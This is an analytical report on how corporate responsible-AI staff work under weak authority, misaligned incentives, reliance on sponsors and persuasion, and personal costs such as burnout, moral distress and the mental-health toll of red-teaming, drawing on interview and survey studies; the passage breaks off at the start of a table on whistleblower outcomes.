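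Staff can get around the shortage of cases by counting a more common event. If the comparison group reports 2,000 threatening messages and the group with the pause reports 1,800, the gap is 3.2 standard errors, and 1 million users are enough. But the company then has to assume that fewer reports mean fewer assaults, which only data on assaults could confirm. Users might also report less because the pause annoyed them. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought inappropriate and misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none.

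### Promotion and shipping

Even a perfect measure of fairness would not determine what the company pays people to do. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees most often reported that their employers judged them on work that generates revenue. Employees who volunteered for responsible-AI work had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. In several cases, companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had gone far outside their job descriptions to investigate possible bias in models about to go live.

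Most of the interviewees saw a mismatch between their company's mission statement and the incentives of teams and individuals. This can happen without bad faith. Senior leaders publish a commitment to benefit society, a division turns its part of the year's plan into a revenue goal, and a team turns that goal into a launch date. By the time a manager reviews an engineer's work, the commitment is no longer part of the assessment. In the interviewees' companies, people then relied on their own values to decide which ethical problems deserved their time.

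Some incentives worked against good ethical judgement. Interviewees told Rakova and colleagues that companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not a problem needed one. Yet several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described problems where the right solution was not to use AI for the feature. An engineer who persuades colleagues to drop a bad model may have little to show at her next review. Researchers' careers depend on publications, and privacy rules can prevent them from publishing work on a company's real data, so they had a reason to study something else.

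Rakova and colleagues conducted their interviews in late 2019, mostly with people already committed to responsible AI. More recent evidence comes from the people ethics staff have to persuade. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, four-fifths of them in the technology industry, about using generative AI responsibly. They then surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Google funded the study.

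One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, described wanting a promotion but being unable to ship a product, when "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae also complained about reviewers who stop a launch without explaining how to proceed, and called the combination a disaster for the company. A second product manager said that talk of responsibility and ethics sometimes came with no clear action item. The lack of a stated standard makes the promotion problem worse, because a manager who would accept some delay to meet one can't plan for it and isn't rewarded for guessing.

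The survey asked people to tick the challenges they or their teams had met in using generative AI responsibly.

| Challenge | Share of 303 respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of clarity on what responsibility looks like | 77% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46% |
| Lack of training | 39% |
| Lack of incentives | 37% |

Twice as many people ticked a lack of clarity as a lack of incentives. That may partly be because it is easier to admit to confusion than to being swayed by a bonus. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, since 83 of the 303 respondents ticked "none" and 232 ticked lack of clarity, so at least 12 must have ticked both. Only about half of the respondents gave their role as product manager, and a fifth worked in IT, so many probably used generative AI in their own work without building products on it.

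Smith and colleagues also compared the working conditions people reported with the responsible-AI practices they said they had adopted, controlling for industry and firm size. People whose employers offered clear incentives had higher odds of adopting six of the eight practices, including audits, bias testing and red-team exercises. These practices take specialists, tools and time. The link with incentives was not statistically significant for the other two, protecting data privacy and documenting data and models, which one person can do alone.

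Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probability. If 30 per cent of people test for bias, doubling the odds raises the share to 46 per cent, not 60. Smith and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that company principles and leadership commitment make some practices up to fourteen times more likely, because fourteen is an odds ratio. The comparison also cannot establish that incentives cause the testing, because a company that cares about fairness may introduce incentives, tools and specialists together, and each respondent reported both their incentives and their testing. Still, the pattern fits the expectation that people do easy tasks unprompted and demanding ones when their employer rewards them.

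Incentives would matter less if a specific person felt responsible for the result. Product managers at larger companies often assumed that another team was handling it, and one trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. The product managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior managers. Engineers and ethics staff in earlier studies described product managers as the people who decide, so each group may be expecting another to take responsibility.

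### Making ethics a target

Several people in these studies suggested making ethics part of how companies measure performance. A colleague had told the man in trust and safety that if he could get the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric related to ethics or fairness, it would change everything. One of Smith and colleagues' product managers wanted senior managers to tell employees how the company would measure them on ethics or fairness. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees hoped that companies would add responsible AI to product teams' key performance indicators (KPIs), the figures a company uses to judge a team's results.

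They wanted the target to apply to product teams, and this matters. Suppose a company instead gave the analyst in the appointment example a target for the accent gap. She would be responsible for a figure that she could change only by persuading the product manager, who controls the schedule. If he had the same target, he would have a reason to pay for the recordings.

Some companies seem to have begun including this work in performance targets. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, by Madaio and colleagues (2024) and Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in which producing good documentation for the continuous evaluation of models had become part of some practitioners' KPIs. In earlier years, people had mostly written such documents on their own initiative. Two studies out of 161 is weak evidence. Documentation was probably chosen as the target because a manager can check that a document exists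 and judge its quality without deciding how fair the model ought to be.

The usual objection is that people will meet the target but miss its purpose. Four possible targets for the team that builds the appointment system show how this could happen.

| Target | What it is meant to achieve | How the team could meet it without helping patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 per cent failed calls for patients with strong accents | Better service for these patients | Test the system on recordings of the mildest accents |
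| A gap of under 5 percentage points between groups | Equal service | Let the service get worse for everyone else |
| A completed impact assessment | An early warning to reviewers | Fill in the form after making the decisions |
| Three weeks of engineers' time for fairness fixes | Capacity to repair faults | Spend the time on the easiest fixes |

Deng and colleagues report that Balayn and colleagues (2023) found many practitioners applying every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picking some to argue that a model was fair. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, some participants came from organisations that already required harm assessments, and many of them found the process bureaucratic. Among these participants, the only three who read ordinary stories mostly listed surface-level harms and routine remedies, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Surprising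 stories engaged some others with the same background, so the boredom may come partly from how companies present the assessments.

Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The employers set up personnel offices and procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good conduct even where practices had not changed. A company with a full set of fairness documents might get similar protection without changing its products.

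Bromley and Powell's argument about the means–ends gap, in which people follow a policy that does not achieve its purpose, raises a different difficulty. Where results are hard to measure, an organisation can put more and more effort into measuring them. Ali and colleagues think this was happening to the people they interviewed. Several spent their time defining metrics for fairness or ethics, because their companies rewarded work through metrics, when they might have been putting useful practices in place. The intern's team was looking for proof that might not exist, and the platform could have added the pause in the meantime.

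Practitioners can set targets without a perfect measure. The case is strongest for setting aside engineers' time, which requires no agreement on what fairness is and addresses a shortage that ethics staff constantly complain of. A limit on failed calls for one group is harder to agree on, but patients would notice the difference if the team met it honestly, and an ethics worker could make cheating harder by choosing the test recordings herself. Company-wide targets, such as a fairness North Star, look less promising because one number would have to cover lending, speech recognition and the spread of threats, and a team could raise it by improving whichever product was easiest to fix.

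## Dependence on leaders and on persuasion

A product manager will take a limit on failed calls seriously only if someone more senior sets it and still enforces it a year later. Ethics staff can't set or enforce such limits themselves, so they need a senior sponsor's support or a mandate from senior management.

A sponsor is a senior leader whose personal support gives a team its budget, access and protection. That support can end if the leader changes their mind or job. A mandate is a right or duty written into the company's rules, such as a requirement that every product pass a fairness review before launch, so it lasts until someone formally changes it.

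Suppose the chief technical officer sponsors the analyst on the appointment system and tells product managers to cooperate with her. They do, until the officer leaves in March. By summer the managers take two weeks to answer her emails, although nobody has abolished her team or announced a new policy. If the company had required a test on accented speech before every launch, the new officer could still scrap the requirement, but he would have to do so in writing, and someone in the legal department might ask why.

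### Support from above

People at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that particular leaders had got them money and staff, which let them work with more product teams and build expensive new datasets. Some managers and executives also took their side when product leaders resisted a fix. But one engineer said that ethics teams existed at "the whims of people in power" and that their work could disappear overnight. Companies laid off several interviewees before the study began or soon after their interviews. One company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked someone else to carry on some of the work as a volunteer.

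Leaders come to support this work for personal reasons. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies about why their employers had put more into responsible AI. One chief executive came back inspired from an academic conference on fairness. Other executives worried about their own reputations as well as the company's. Some held back because they did not want to set a precedent that people would later hold them to, or because an earlier attempt had not succeeded. One leader's support was enough only if that leader was very powerful, the company was hierarchical, or the company was small and its leaders agreed with each other.

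A team usually needs a sponsor to get a mandate. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees started with an optional release review and went "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Leaders made the review compulsory once the interviewees had worked out how to run it and product teams had got used to it.

A mandate makes the job easier, but ethics staff still have to persuade people. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *RAI Advocacy* (2025), interviewed 22 people who pressed for responsible AI inside technology organisations. One said that a written policy meant her team had to justify itself less. But a policy requiring fairness does not explain how to make a particular product fair, so someone still has to work that out with the engineers. Many advocates also avoided invoking policy when they could. One compared it to a hammer and said he preferred to tap the nail lightly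 into place and let someone else drive it in.

Senior people can also override a mandate. An applied scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study joined a high-priority launch at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures. The scientist was told that the product would ship in three months: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

### Working with whoever is willing

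A sponsor can get the analyst a meeting with a product team but cannot make the engineers care about what she tells them. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed offered templates and training, and its governance team also coached project teams personally and brought in the researchers to help. Yet responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended. When the researchers asked a data scientist whether a project raised any concerns, the data scientist immediately said no.

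Without a mandate, ethics staff therefore look for colleagues who want to work with them. The product teams that agreed to work with Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees often had a member with a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. Ali and colleagues describe other teams that reacted defensively, or acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it. Some tried to hand the whole problem to the ethics staff, who did not know the model well enough to fix it. Ethics staff worked closely with the people who cared and sometimes gave up on the rest. One advocate in Duran and colleagues' study had tried to win over everyone, found it draining, and now spent most of her limited time on people who already cared.

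This is a sensible choice for each person who makes it, but it can leave most of the faults unrepaired. Suppose a company has 40 product teams, of which 10 welcome the analyst and 30 are indifferent, and she can review 10 products a year. Suppose one in ten of the welcoming teams' products has a serious fault, and three in ten of the others, because teams that ignore her are careless in other ways too. If she reviews the welcoming teams, she finds one fault and they fix it. If she reviews ten indifferent teams, she finds three faults, but they fix only a quarter of what she reports, so she can expect 0.75 repairs. Reviewing the welcoming teams therefore gets slightly more repaired, although nine of the company's ten faults are elsewhere. If she could require repairs, reviewing the indifferent teams would get three faults fixed instead of one.

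These numbers are invented, and none of the studies measured whether indifferent teams have worse products. But it would be surprising if the teams with the riskiest products also happened to have the most goodwill.

The ethics worker's personality matters too. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that even resistant people warmed to someone who was thoughtful, pleasant to work with and good at following up on emails. An equally competent but less likeable colleague would presumably get fewer products fixed. The need for support also affects which problems staff choose. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees favoured products with many users, where they could claim a large effect, and small faults that were quick to fix. This is partly sensible, since a fault in a popular product harms more people, but fixing a serious fault in an obscure product does little for a team's reputation.

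### Reorganisations

A reorganisation, or "reorg", changes which teams exist and whom they report to. A sponsor's support and a colleague's goodwill depend on relationships between particular people, so a single reorganisation can end both.

An intern at a large company worked on a team that had three different bosses in his three months there. He told Ali and colleagues that he could not find out what his predecessors had learned, so he risked repeating projects that others had already tried. He thought managers had come to treat the company's structure like its platform, repeatedly adjusting it in the hope of raising a metric slightly.

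Ali and colleagues infer that reorganisations also destroy the relationships that ethics staff depend on. Several interviewees complained of frequent reorganisations, but the researchers do not report how many relationships were broken, and one internship is a small sample. If an ethics worker needs three months to win a product manager's trust, for example, she would spend a quarter of her time rebuilding it if the company reorganised once a year, and half if it reorganised twice.

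Reorganisations are stressful for product teams too, but their launch dates are in the company's plans, so new managers inherit them. A manager's promise to test for accents may never have been written down. Work lasts better when staff build it into shared systems. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had added fairness metrics to their company's A/B testing platform, where every team running a test would see them even if managers changed. One interviewee pointed out that engineers could still see the metric and do nothing.

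A reorganisation could occasionally help by replacing a hostile boss. An interviewee told Wang and colleagues that most engineers who dislike their manager can move to another team, but a company often has only one responsible-AI team. People who cannot work with that team's manager may have to leave the company, and they take what they know with them.

### Start-ups and large companies

Most research on ethics staff concerns large companies, where a team may need support from several vice-presidents. In a start-up, staff might need to persuade only the founder. Of the 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed, four worked at companies with 10 to 100 employees and eight at companies with more than 50,000.

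Small companies had some advantages. One made hiring software and needed the trust of small firms and underserved communities, so it would have lost customers if its product had been biased. One interviewee's company had registered as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits it to benefiting the public as well as its shareholders. Two interviewees said outside grants had paid for longer work on fairness than their companies could otherwise have afforded.

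Start-ups, however, depend heavily on investors. Wang and colleagues suggest that a start-up has more room to follow its principles when it is not trying to raise money, because it has less need to show investors a profit. A founder who supports fairness work might therefore cut it before the next funding round, even if she still values it.

Two interviewees at very large companies thought that established firms had more room for work that did not bring in revenue. One said his company hoped to keep employees for a long time and could afford to train them in responsible AI, whereas start-ups might try to hire people who already knew it. Large companies also have privacy and security reviews to which ethics staff can add their own questions, but they have far more to review. An interviewee in finance described thousands of teams working on thousands of models, about 80 per cent of which never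 went into use, so nobody could join every project at the start.

This comparison rests on a handful of remarks, and the people who praised large companies worked at them. It suggests that ethics staff in a start-up have fewer people to persuade but can lose all support for their work when one of those people changes priorities. In companies of all sizes, interviewees said that funding for responsible AI rose and fell with how well the business was doing.

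### What each tactic costs

Duran and colleagues identified 14 strategies that advocates used to win support. Sixteen of the 22 advocates worked at the same company as two of the authors, who are at Microsoft, and only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Those sixteen probably spoke more frankly to colleagues than they would have to strangers. But the advocates were describing their own successes, and the researchers did not interview the people the advocates had persuaded.

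**Presenting ethics as product quality.** The doctoral student who found her colleagues so willing to help told Ali and colleagues that she approached product teams with the offer "I'm here to help you make a better product." Fixing many ethical faults does improve the product, for example when a telephone system cannot understand some patients. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees used the argument as a tactic, while others sincerely saw fairness as part of making the product work for every user. The argument is weaker when quality and ethics diverge. An engineer wanted to promote better local content so that people could take part in civic life, but the product team objected that such a "little sliver of content" would not move its main metrics.

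The same doctoral student rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded. One of Duran and colleagues' advocates would drop the official terms if they annoyed people, and ask the team to imagine three things going wrong in a year's time and how it might prevent them. This gets the work done, but colleagues may never learn that it was ethics work, which won't help ethics staff when they next ask for money. Duran and colleagues also cite research in which employees became more willing to raise ethical issues after hearing others do so, an effect that is lost when staff avoid the subject.

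Careful wording doesn't always work either. One advocate refined her business argument with her managers, then built a presentation to an executive around what customers wanted. The executive kept bringing the discussion back to race and thought she was calling the technology racist.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that citing regulation, including laws still to come, was the most effective way to change what product teams did. A project manager said that if one lawyer declares something a legal requirement, that overrides any disagreement among executives. Regulation also attracts resources, and some companies had whole teams documenting models or checking how they delivered advertisements. But staff then do the work the law requires. One person's team had worked on making systems easier to understand until it moved to compliance. The person said it then served the company more than the people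 using its products.

The law can discourage the work too. Wang and colleagues' interviewees described rules that restrict collecting the personal data needed to measure bias, and one worked around them by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender. Some companies prepared early for stricter rules, while others feared that doing more than current law required might conflict with later laws. Arguments based on upcoming regulation also become less persuasive if the regulation doesn't come. Duran and colleagues did their interviews when US policy favoured responsible AI, and they warn that advocacy might be different in another political climate.

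**Finding the influential person.** The man in trust and safety who had hoped for a North Star metric related to ethics asked around in each team to find out whose opinion counted. He then worked with the manager and an engineer to decide who should attend when he presented his results. One of Duran and colleagues' advocates suggested finding out who usually briefed an executive on customer feedback and having that person present the findings. This work takes time away from testing products, and a reorganisation can end the relationships it builds.

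An interviewee at a social media company told Wang and colleagues about "time-boxes", in which a product team agreed to delay its launch by a set number of weeks and show during that time that it was working on a problem. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. But they promised only to work on the problem, not to fix it, so it could still affect users after launch.

All of Wang and colleagues' interviewees named fear of bad press as a major reason for companies to act, and several kept lists of other companies' public failures to show to colleagues. The same fear led one company to refuse to mention its responsible-AI work publicly, in case journalists found fault with it.

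Familiar scandals may also bore people who don't see themselves in them. Nahar and colleagues suspected that press coverage had taught data scientists to think of fairness as a matter of race and gender, and so to dismiss it if their own project involved neither. Their surprising stories therefore described harm from each participant's own kind of system. In one, a program that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repair, until the one employee who needs it gets stuck inside for hours.

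The 29 practitioners first looked for possible harms in their own projects without reading any stories. They then did this again for a different fairness goal after reading either ordinary or surprising stories.

| Stories in the second task | Average time without stories | Average time with stories | New categories of harm per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
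| Surprising | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

By these figures, readers of the surprising stories spent twice as long as readers of the ordinary ones, though the paper's introduction gives the difference as ten times. The gain in new categories of harm was larger, at more than fourfold.

Two participants began by dismissing responsible AI outright. One found the stories possible but very implausible, then conceded that his code-generating tool might work badly for code not written in English. The five who were already committed to responsible AI did about equally well with surprising and ordinary stories, so the method seems to suit the unconvinced, the people ethics workers need to persuade. But it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants and nine replied. The six who had read surprising stories reported changes such as recruiting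 more varied people for data collection, but people who had changed nothing may have been less likely to answer. The surprising stories also risk exaggeration. They scored slightly lower for relevance than the ordinary ones, and the researchers admit that some were overly dramatic.

### Which concerns survive

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result of this bargaining "minimum viable ethics". They found three arguments that could persuade a product team: that the law required a change, that it would improve the product for users, or that it would end a public crisis. A project manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to start a fix that clearly made the product perform worse when there was no legal risk in the near future. Other interviewees qualified this rule for small groups of users.

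| | Fix costs the product little | Fix costs the product a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal risk soon** | Likely to go ahead | Can go ahead, because lawyers can insist |
| **No legal risk soon** | Can go ahead if enough users benefit | Almost never goes ahead without a crisis |

Under this rule, the accent fault in the appointment system might get fixed, because many patients would notice it and the clinic might fear a discrimination claim. The social platform would probably not add the pause before sharing, even if the pause prevented assaults at little cost, because the company would lose revenue and no law would require the change.

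A crisis can temporarily reduce the need for persuasion. During elections or public unrest, product teams were more willing to accept changes, and some ethics staff could alter a model as they saw fit. One engineer's tool for sorting sensitive content in these periods led to a broader project on such content. But people also act hastily in a crisis. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. Staff who worked on generative AI at different companies also said that some faults that later made the news were known before release but left unfixed.

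Arguments about quality and risk can also lead companies to do harm. A company can avoid an embarrassing answer by blocking or changing outputs that contain terms for certain identities, but then the system can no longer talk about those groups. Leaders at one platform wanted to cut back all civic and political content to make the platform more entertaining, until an integrity team argued for keeping the parts with social value.

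Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff also dropped or reduced proposals because they expected product teams to refuse. These proposals leave no record of a refusal, so a company could truthfully report that it had accepted most of what its ethics staff asked for. Many interviewees also thought others should make the final decision. The applied scientist who had been told to do his best was frustrated when teams cut corners, but believed that product managers should weigh ethics against usefulness and cost.

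### Is the business case the best argument?

The argument for appealing to profit is strong. Ten of Wang and colleagues' 16 interviewees said that responsible AI came second to a product's usefulness and financial success. An ethics worker with no authority who ignores these priorities will probably lose, and users will be worse off than if she had won a smaller fix on commercial grounds. One interviewee said that his team tried to be "a steering wheel" and not a gate. Responsible AI can also bring real commercial benefits. For example, a small company that can't afford to train huge models may be able to compete on trust.

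One objection is that a business case for ethics work covers only the concerns that are profitable to address. It can also backfire: if an analyst persuades a product manager that fairness raises engagement, and an A/B test then shows that it lowers engagement, the manager has a reason to drop it. Companies may also find that appearing responsible costs less than acting responsibly. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsibility work is enough, so a company competing on responsibility needn't do much.

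Wang and colleagues share some of these doubts. They write that strategies that work within capitalism may be "more of a patch than a treatment" for the underlying problem, and that they do not fully endorse every tactic they list. Two of the three authors worked for a responsible-AI company, and they acknowledge that people in their position may find it easier to recommend gradual improvements.

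The business case has also not been shown to work better than a moral one. None of these studies compared the two on similar products, and staff who always avoid moral language never find out how colleagues would respond to it. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees reported that appealing to people's morals often worked. Moral appeals would probably work best on an engineer who can easily make the change herself, and worst on a manager who would have to miss a launch date.

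Making the business case is therefore a reasonable first choice for faults that also make a product worse, and these may well be the majority. It can also earn a team the credibility to ask for a mandate, as happened with the optional reviews that became compulsory. But if the mandate requires reviewers to consider only legal risk and product quality, the pause before sharing will fail the review for the same reason it failed without one. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees hoped that regulation and industry standards would cover some of the concerns their companies had no commercial reason to address.

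## Personal costs of raising concerns

Ethics workers who rely on persuasion to win changes depend on their standing in the company, and they risk some of it each time they object to a product. Ali and colleagues call this the individualisation of risk, meaning that the risks of raising a concern shift from the organisation to the person who raises it. Suppose an analyst reports a fault in how an appointment system handles accents, and the product manager fixes it. The company avoids complaints and perhaps a lawsuit, but the manager misses his launch date and knows that the analyst's report caused the delay.

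### Four kinds of cost

| Cost | What it means | How it might happen to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Slower promotion | Raising concerns counts for little, or counts against her, at review time | She spent the spring on a test that improved none of the company's metrics |
| Retaliation or job loss | Someone punishes her for the concern, or pushes her out | She emails a vice-president, and the manager gets her moved to another project |
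| Burnout | Chronic stress at work exhausts her | She reviews ten products a year alone and sees no end to it |
| Moral distress | She knows what is right and cannot do it | The system launches, and she reads complaints from the patients she knew it would fail |

Slower promotion, retaliation, burnout and moral distress can occur separately, though people often confuse them. An analyst may be promoted more slowly even if her manager likes her, because the manager has nothing to put in her review. Retaliation requires someone to punish her for what she said, so she may lose her job in a layoff of her whole team without it being retaliation. Staff can burn out even if they win most of their arguments, and can feel moral distress even with a light workload.

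Burnout and moral distress also have different remedies. A holiday or an extra colleague might relieve an employee's burnout but would not help with a fault she has no authority to fix. The power to pause a launch would ease her moral distress but might also bring her more reviews and angry phone calls.

### How missing authority leads to personal costs

A man working in trust and safety told Ali and colleagues why he had left his previous company, where he had started the AI ethics work. If a problem came up shortly before or after a launch, he would be the one to see it and would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", and he realised he would have no protection. The company also did not acknowledge how stressful this was. He thought ethics staff were often too junior to be telling a team to cancel its launch.

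An ethics worker who finds a serious fault but has no authority to stop a launch can keep quiet, keep asking, go over the manager's head or leave. Keeping quiet is likely to cause moral distress. Asking repeatedly is tiring and may earn the worker a reputation for obstruction, and going over the manager's head invites retaliation. The man in trust and safety chose to leave before he had to pick one of the others. With the authority to stop a launch, he could have treated such a discovery as routine. He would have placed a hold, a senior person would have decided, and nobody would have had reason to see it as a personal attack.

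A woman who had moved from a large technology company to a non-profit also told the researchers that "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do". The company had no step in its process for slowing a product down, so she had to appeal to its leaders.

Evidence on promotion is thin, and none of the interview studies compares the promotion rates of ethics staff with those of other employees. Performance reviews that reward launches and product metrics put ethics work at a disadvantage. Deng et al. found several studies in which practitioners reported that coworkers avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources. Deng et al. also describe many of the existing jobs as fragile and insecure.

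The conditions that cause moral distress are better documented. In many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said they lacked the resources to do the work to the standard they wanted. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, most of whom did not work in ethics. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38 per cent) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among people who had noticed ethical problems in their employer's software, 30 of 121 (25 per cent) could rarely or never intervene. The survey did not cover how they felt about this, so it cannot show how many were distressed.

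### Staff from marginalised groups

Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups were more likely to face these pressures. One, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people most invested in the work tended to come from such groups, and that the work "hits differently" for someone who has experienced discrimination. She often felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening, even outside her own team.

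People who have been harmed by a biased system may recognise the next one sooner and find it harder to ignore, which is a plausible reason for them to speak up more. Marginalised people may also be overrepresented in these jobs. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, wrote in a 2022 newsletter, reposted by a user on a forum run by the trade association CompTIA, that women and people of colour tend to gravitate towards AI ethics.

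Each objection may also be harder on them. The doctoral student thought engineering culture allowed people to tear each other down instead of offering thoughtful criticism. Some responses she received in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist and misogynist threads on Reddit. She felt that someone in her position could not simply shut such a conversation down and had to stay diplomatic.

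Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who worked on AI ethics at Google and whose departure in December 2020 was widely reported. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

Olson and colleagues' survey seems to contradict this account. Women were more likely than men to take ethical concerns to senior colleagues and to feel that the company valued their opinions. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued and to report that their feedback had influenced the product.

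However, the two largest groups in the sample were 62 white men from the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 61 Black women from the Global South. Seventy-two respondents were South African. Race, gender and country overlapped so much that the survey can barely separate their effects. The researchers describe significant differences between regions, and between men from one region and women from the other, but none between men and women from the same region. Olson and colleagues suggest that South African companies may involve employees more in decisions, and they point to *ubuntu*, a philosophy of shared moral responsibility.

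The survey shows that Ali and colleagues' finding may not apply everywhere. It does not refute the finding, because their interviewees mostly worked in a different business culture and had jobs that required them to object. Ali and colleagues did not measure whether women or people of colour raised more concerns or suffered more for doing so, and 60 per cent of their interviewees were men.

### Burnout among ethics staff

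Burnout among ethics staff first drew wide attention in 2022. In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, Heikkilä (2022) reported that Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, began having regular breakdowns after two years at the company. Mitchell realized she was burnt out only after talking to a therapist, and took medical leave. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in responsible-AI teams.

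Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said, "I burned out really hard at one point." *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022), the IAPP privacy association's summary of the same reporting, adds that some companies had begun offering extra pay and mental health support. In her newsletter, Heikkilä blamed employers for expecting individuals to fix large social problems without proper support. She also mentioned the aggressive online criticism of ethics staff, which better management inside the company would not have stopped.

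In a more recent review, Deng and colleagues write that understaffing is widely cited as a major driver of burnout, because people take on work beyond their formal roles to keep responsible AI going. They cite six papers for this, a small share of those they reviewed. One of the six seems to be Olson and colleagues' survey, whose published questions include none about burnout or workload. Understaffing plausibly exhausts people, but the evidence is mostly practitioners' accounts of their own jobs, and the review gives no burnout rate.

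Some ethics staff have burned out badly, including people who led well-known teams. But none of this research compares them with other people in the technology industry. Engineers also work to tight deadlines, get called at night when systems fail and worry about layoffs. The research therefore can't show that ethics staff burn out more often than their colleagues, or that a lack of authority causes their burnout.

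A comparison would need a lot of people. Suppose that 40 per cent of ethics staff and 30 per cent of engineers at the same companies score as burnt out on the same questionnaire. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.4 × 0.6/*n* + 0.3 × 0.7/*n*) = √(0.45/*n*).

With 100 people in each group, this comes to 6.7 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. To detect such a gap four times in five, researchers need it to be 2.80 standard errors, as in the test of the sharing pause. This gives

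*n* = 0.45 × (2.80/0.10)² = 353.

Researchers would need to survey about 350 ethics staff and as many engineers, far more people than any of the interview studies reached. Even then, the survey would miss everyone who had already burned out and left. To include them, researchers would have to follow people from when they were hired, which would take years.

### Testing models on disturbing content

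Some ethics staff take part in red-team exercises, and companies also have specialist red-teamers, many of them on contract. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this work carries its own risks to mental health. Content moderators look at harmful material that other people have made, whereas red-teamers have to get the model to produce it by playing someone with bad intentions. They then document the result and start again. To test whether a model would help write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists.

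Red-teamers may suffer moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong. This differs from moral distress because a red-teamer may be free to act as she thinks right, and the company has asked her to play the villain for a good purpose. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. Two people who had done red-teaming wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 that "it takes a deep emotional toll".

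Pendse and colleagues did not measure red-teamers' health, and much of their argument relies on comparisons with other activities. The most relevant is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner whenever she answered wrongly. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, which is closer to testing a chatbot. Pendse and colleagues also cite research on soldiers who have killed and on slaughterhouse workers, but these comparisons are less convincing because a red-teamer hurts nobody.

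Some testers are fine, including Anthropic's red-teamers, who said in questionnaires about their well-being that they felt positive about the tasks. How the work affects testers probably depends on the material, the hours and whether they can stop.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical work on the psychological impact of red-teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still called research on red-teamers' mental health limited, including research on how the risk varies with the severity of the content.

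Researchers borrow from studies of content moderators. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) cites research linking long exposure to harmful content and poor support to burnout, secondary trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. It also notes that research on how employers can protect these workers has focused on full-time moderators, so less is known about people who do such work piecemeal through online platforms.

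The evidence on moderators also has gaps. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) notes that comparisons with customer support workers are hard to interpret, because support workers may already be very distressed after dealing with frustrated customers all day. The moderators in that study were also not assessed before they started the job, so some may already have been unwell.

The red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) consistently said that their organisations did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. The teams that fixed the problems they found were usually larger and better resourced. One woman described a team that tested for AI-generated pornography and at first consisted mostly of men. When male testers said they were uncomfortable, they moved to other work or left, and managers replaced them with women until, she said, women did all of this testing. If her account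 of this one team is accurate, managers responded to complaints about the work by finding other people to do it, and the women who took it over may have had less power to refuse.

Companies may also have good reasons to want testers from particular groups. *Dark and Bright Side* studies red-teaming by people who are the targets of stereotypes, and suggests that their experience can help find and address harms to their own group. But these testers are looking for insults about themselves and their group. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do this kind of content work, recommends support tailored to individuals, covering well-being, tools, recruitment and retention. It adds that offering support is not enough unless every level of the organisation, including its leaders, actively promotes it.

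### What happens to whistleblowers

The man in trust and safety expected he would have to become a whistleblower. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives some idea of what he might have faced. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched each one through interviews, news reports and academic sources. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

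| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of cases | Number of cases |
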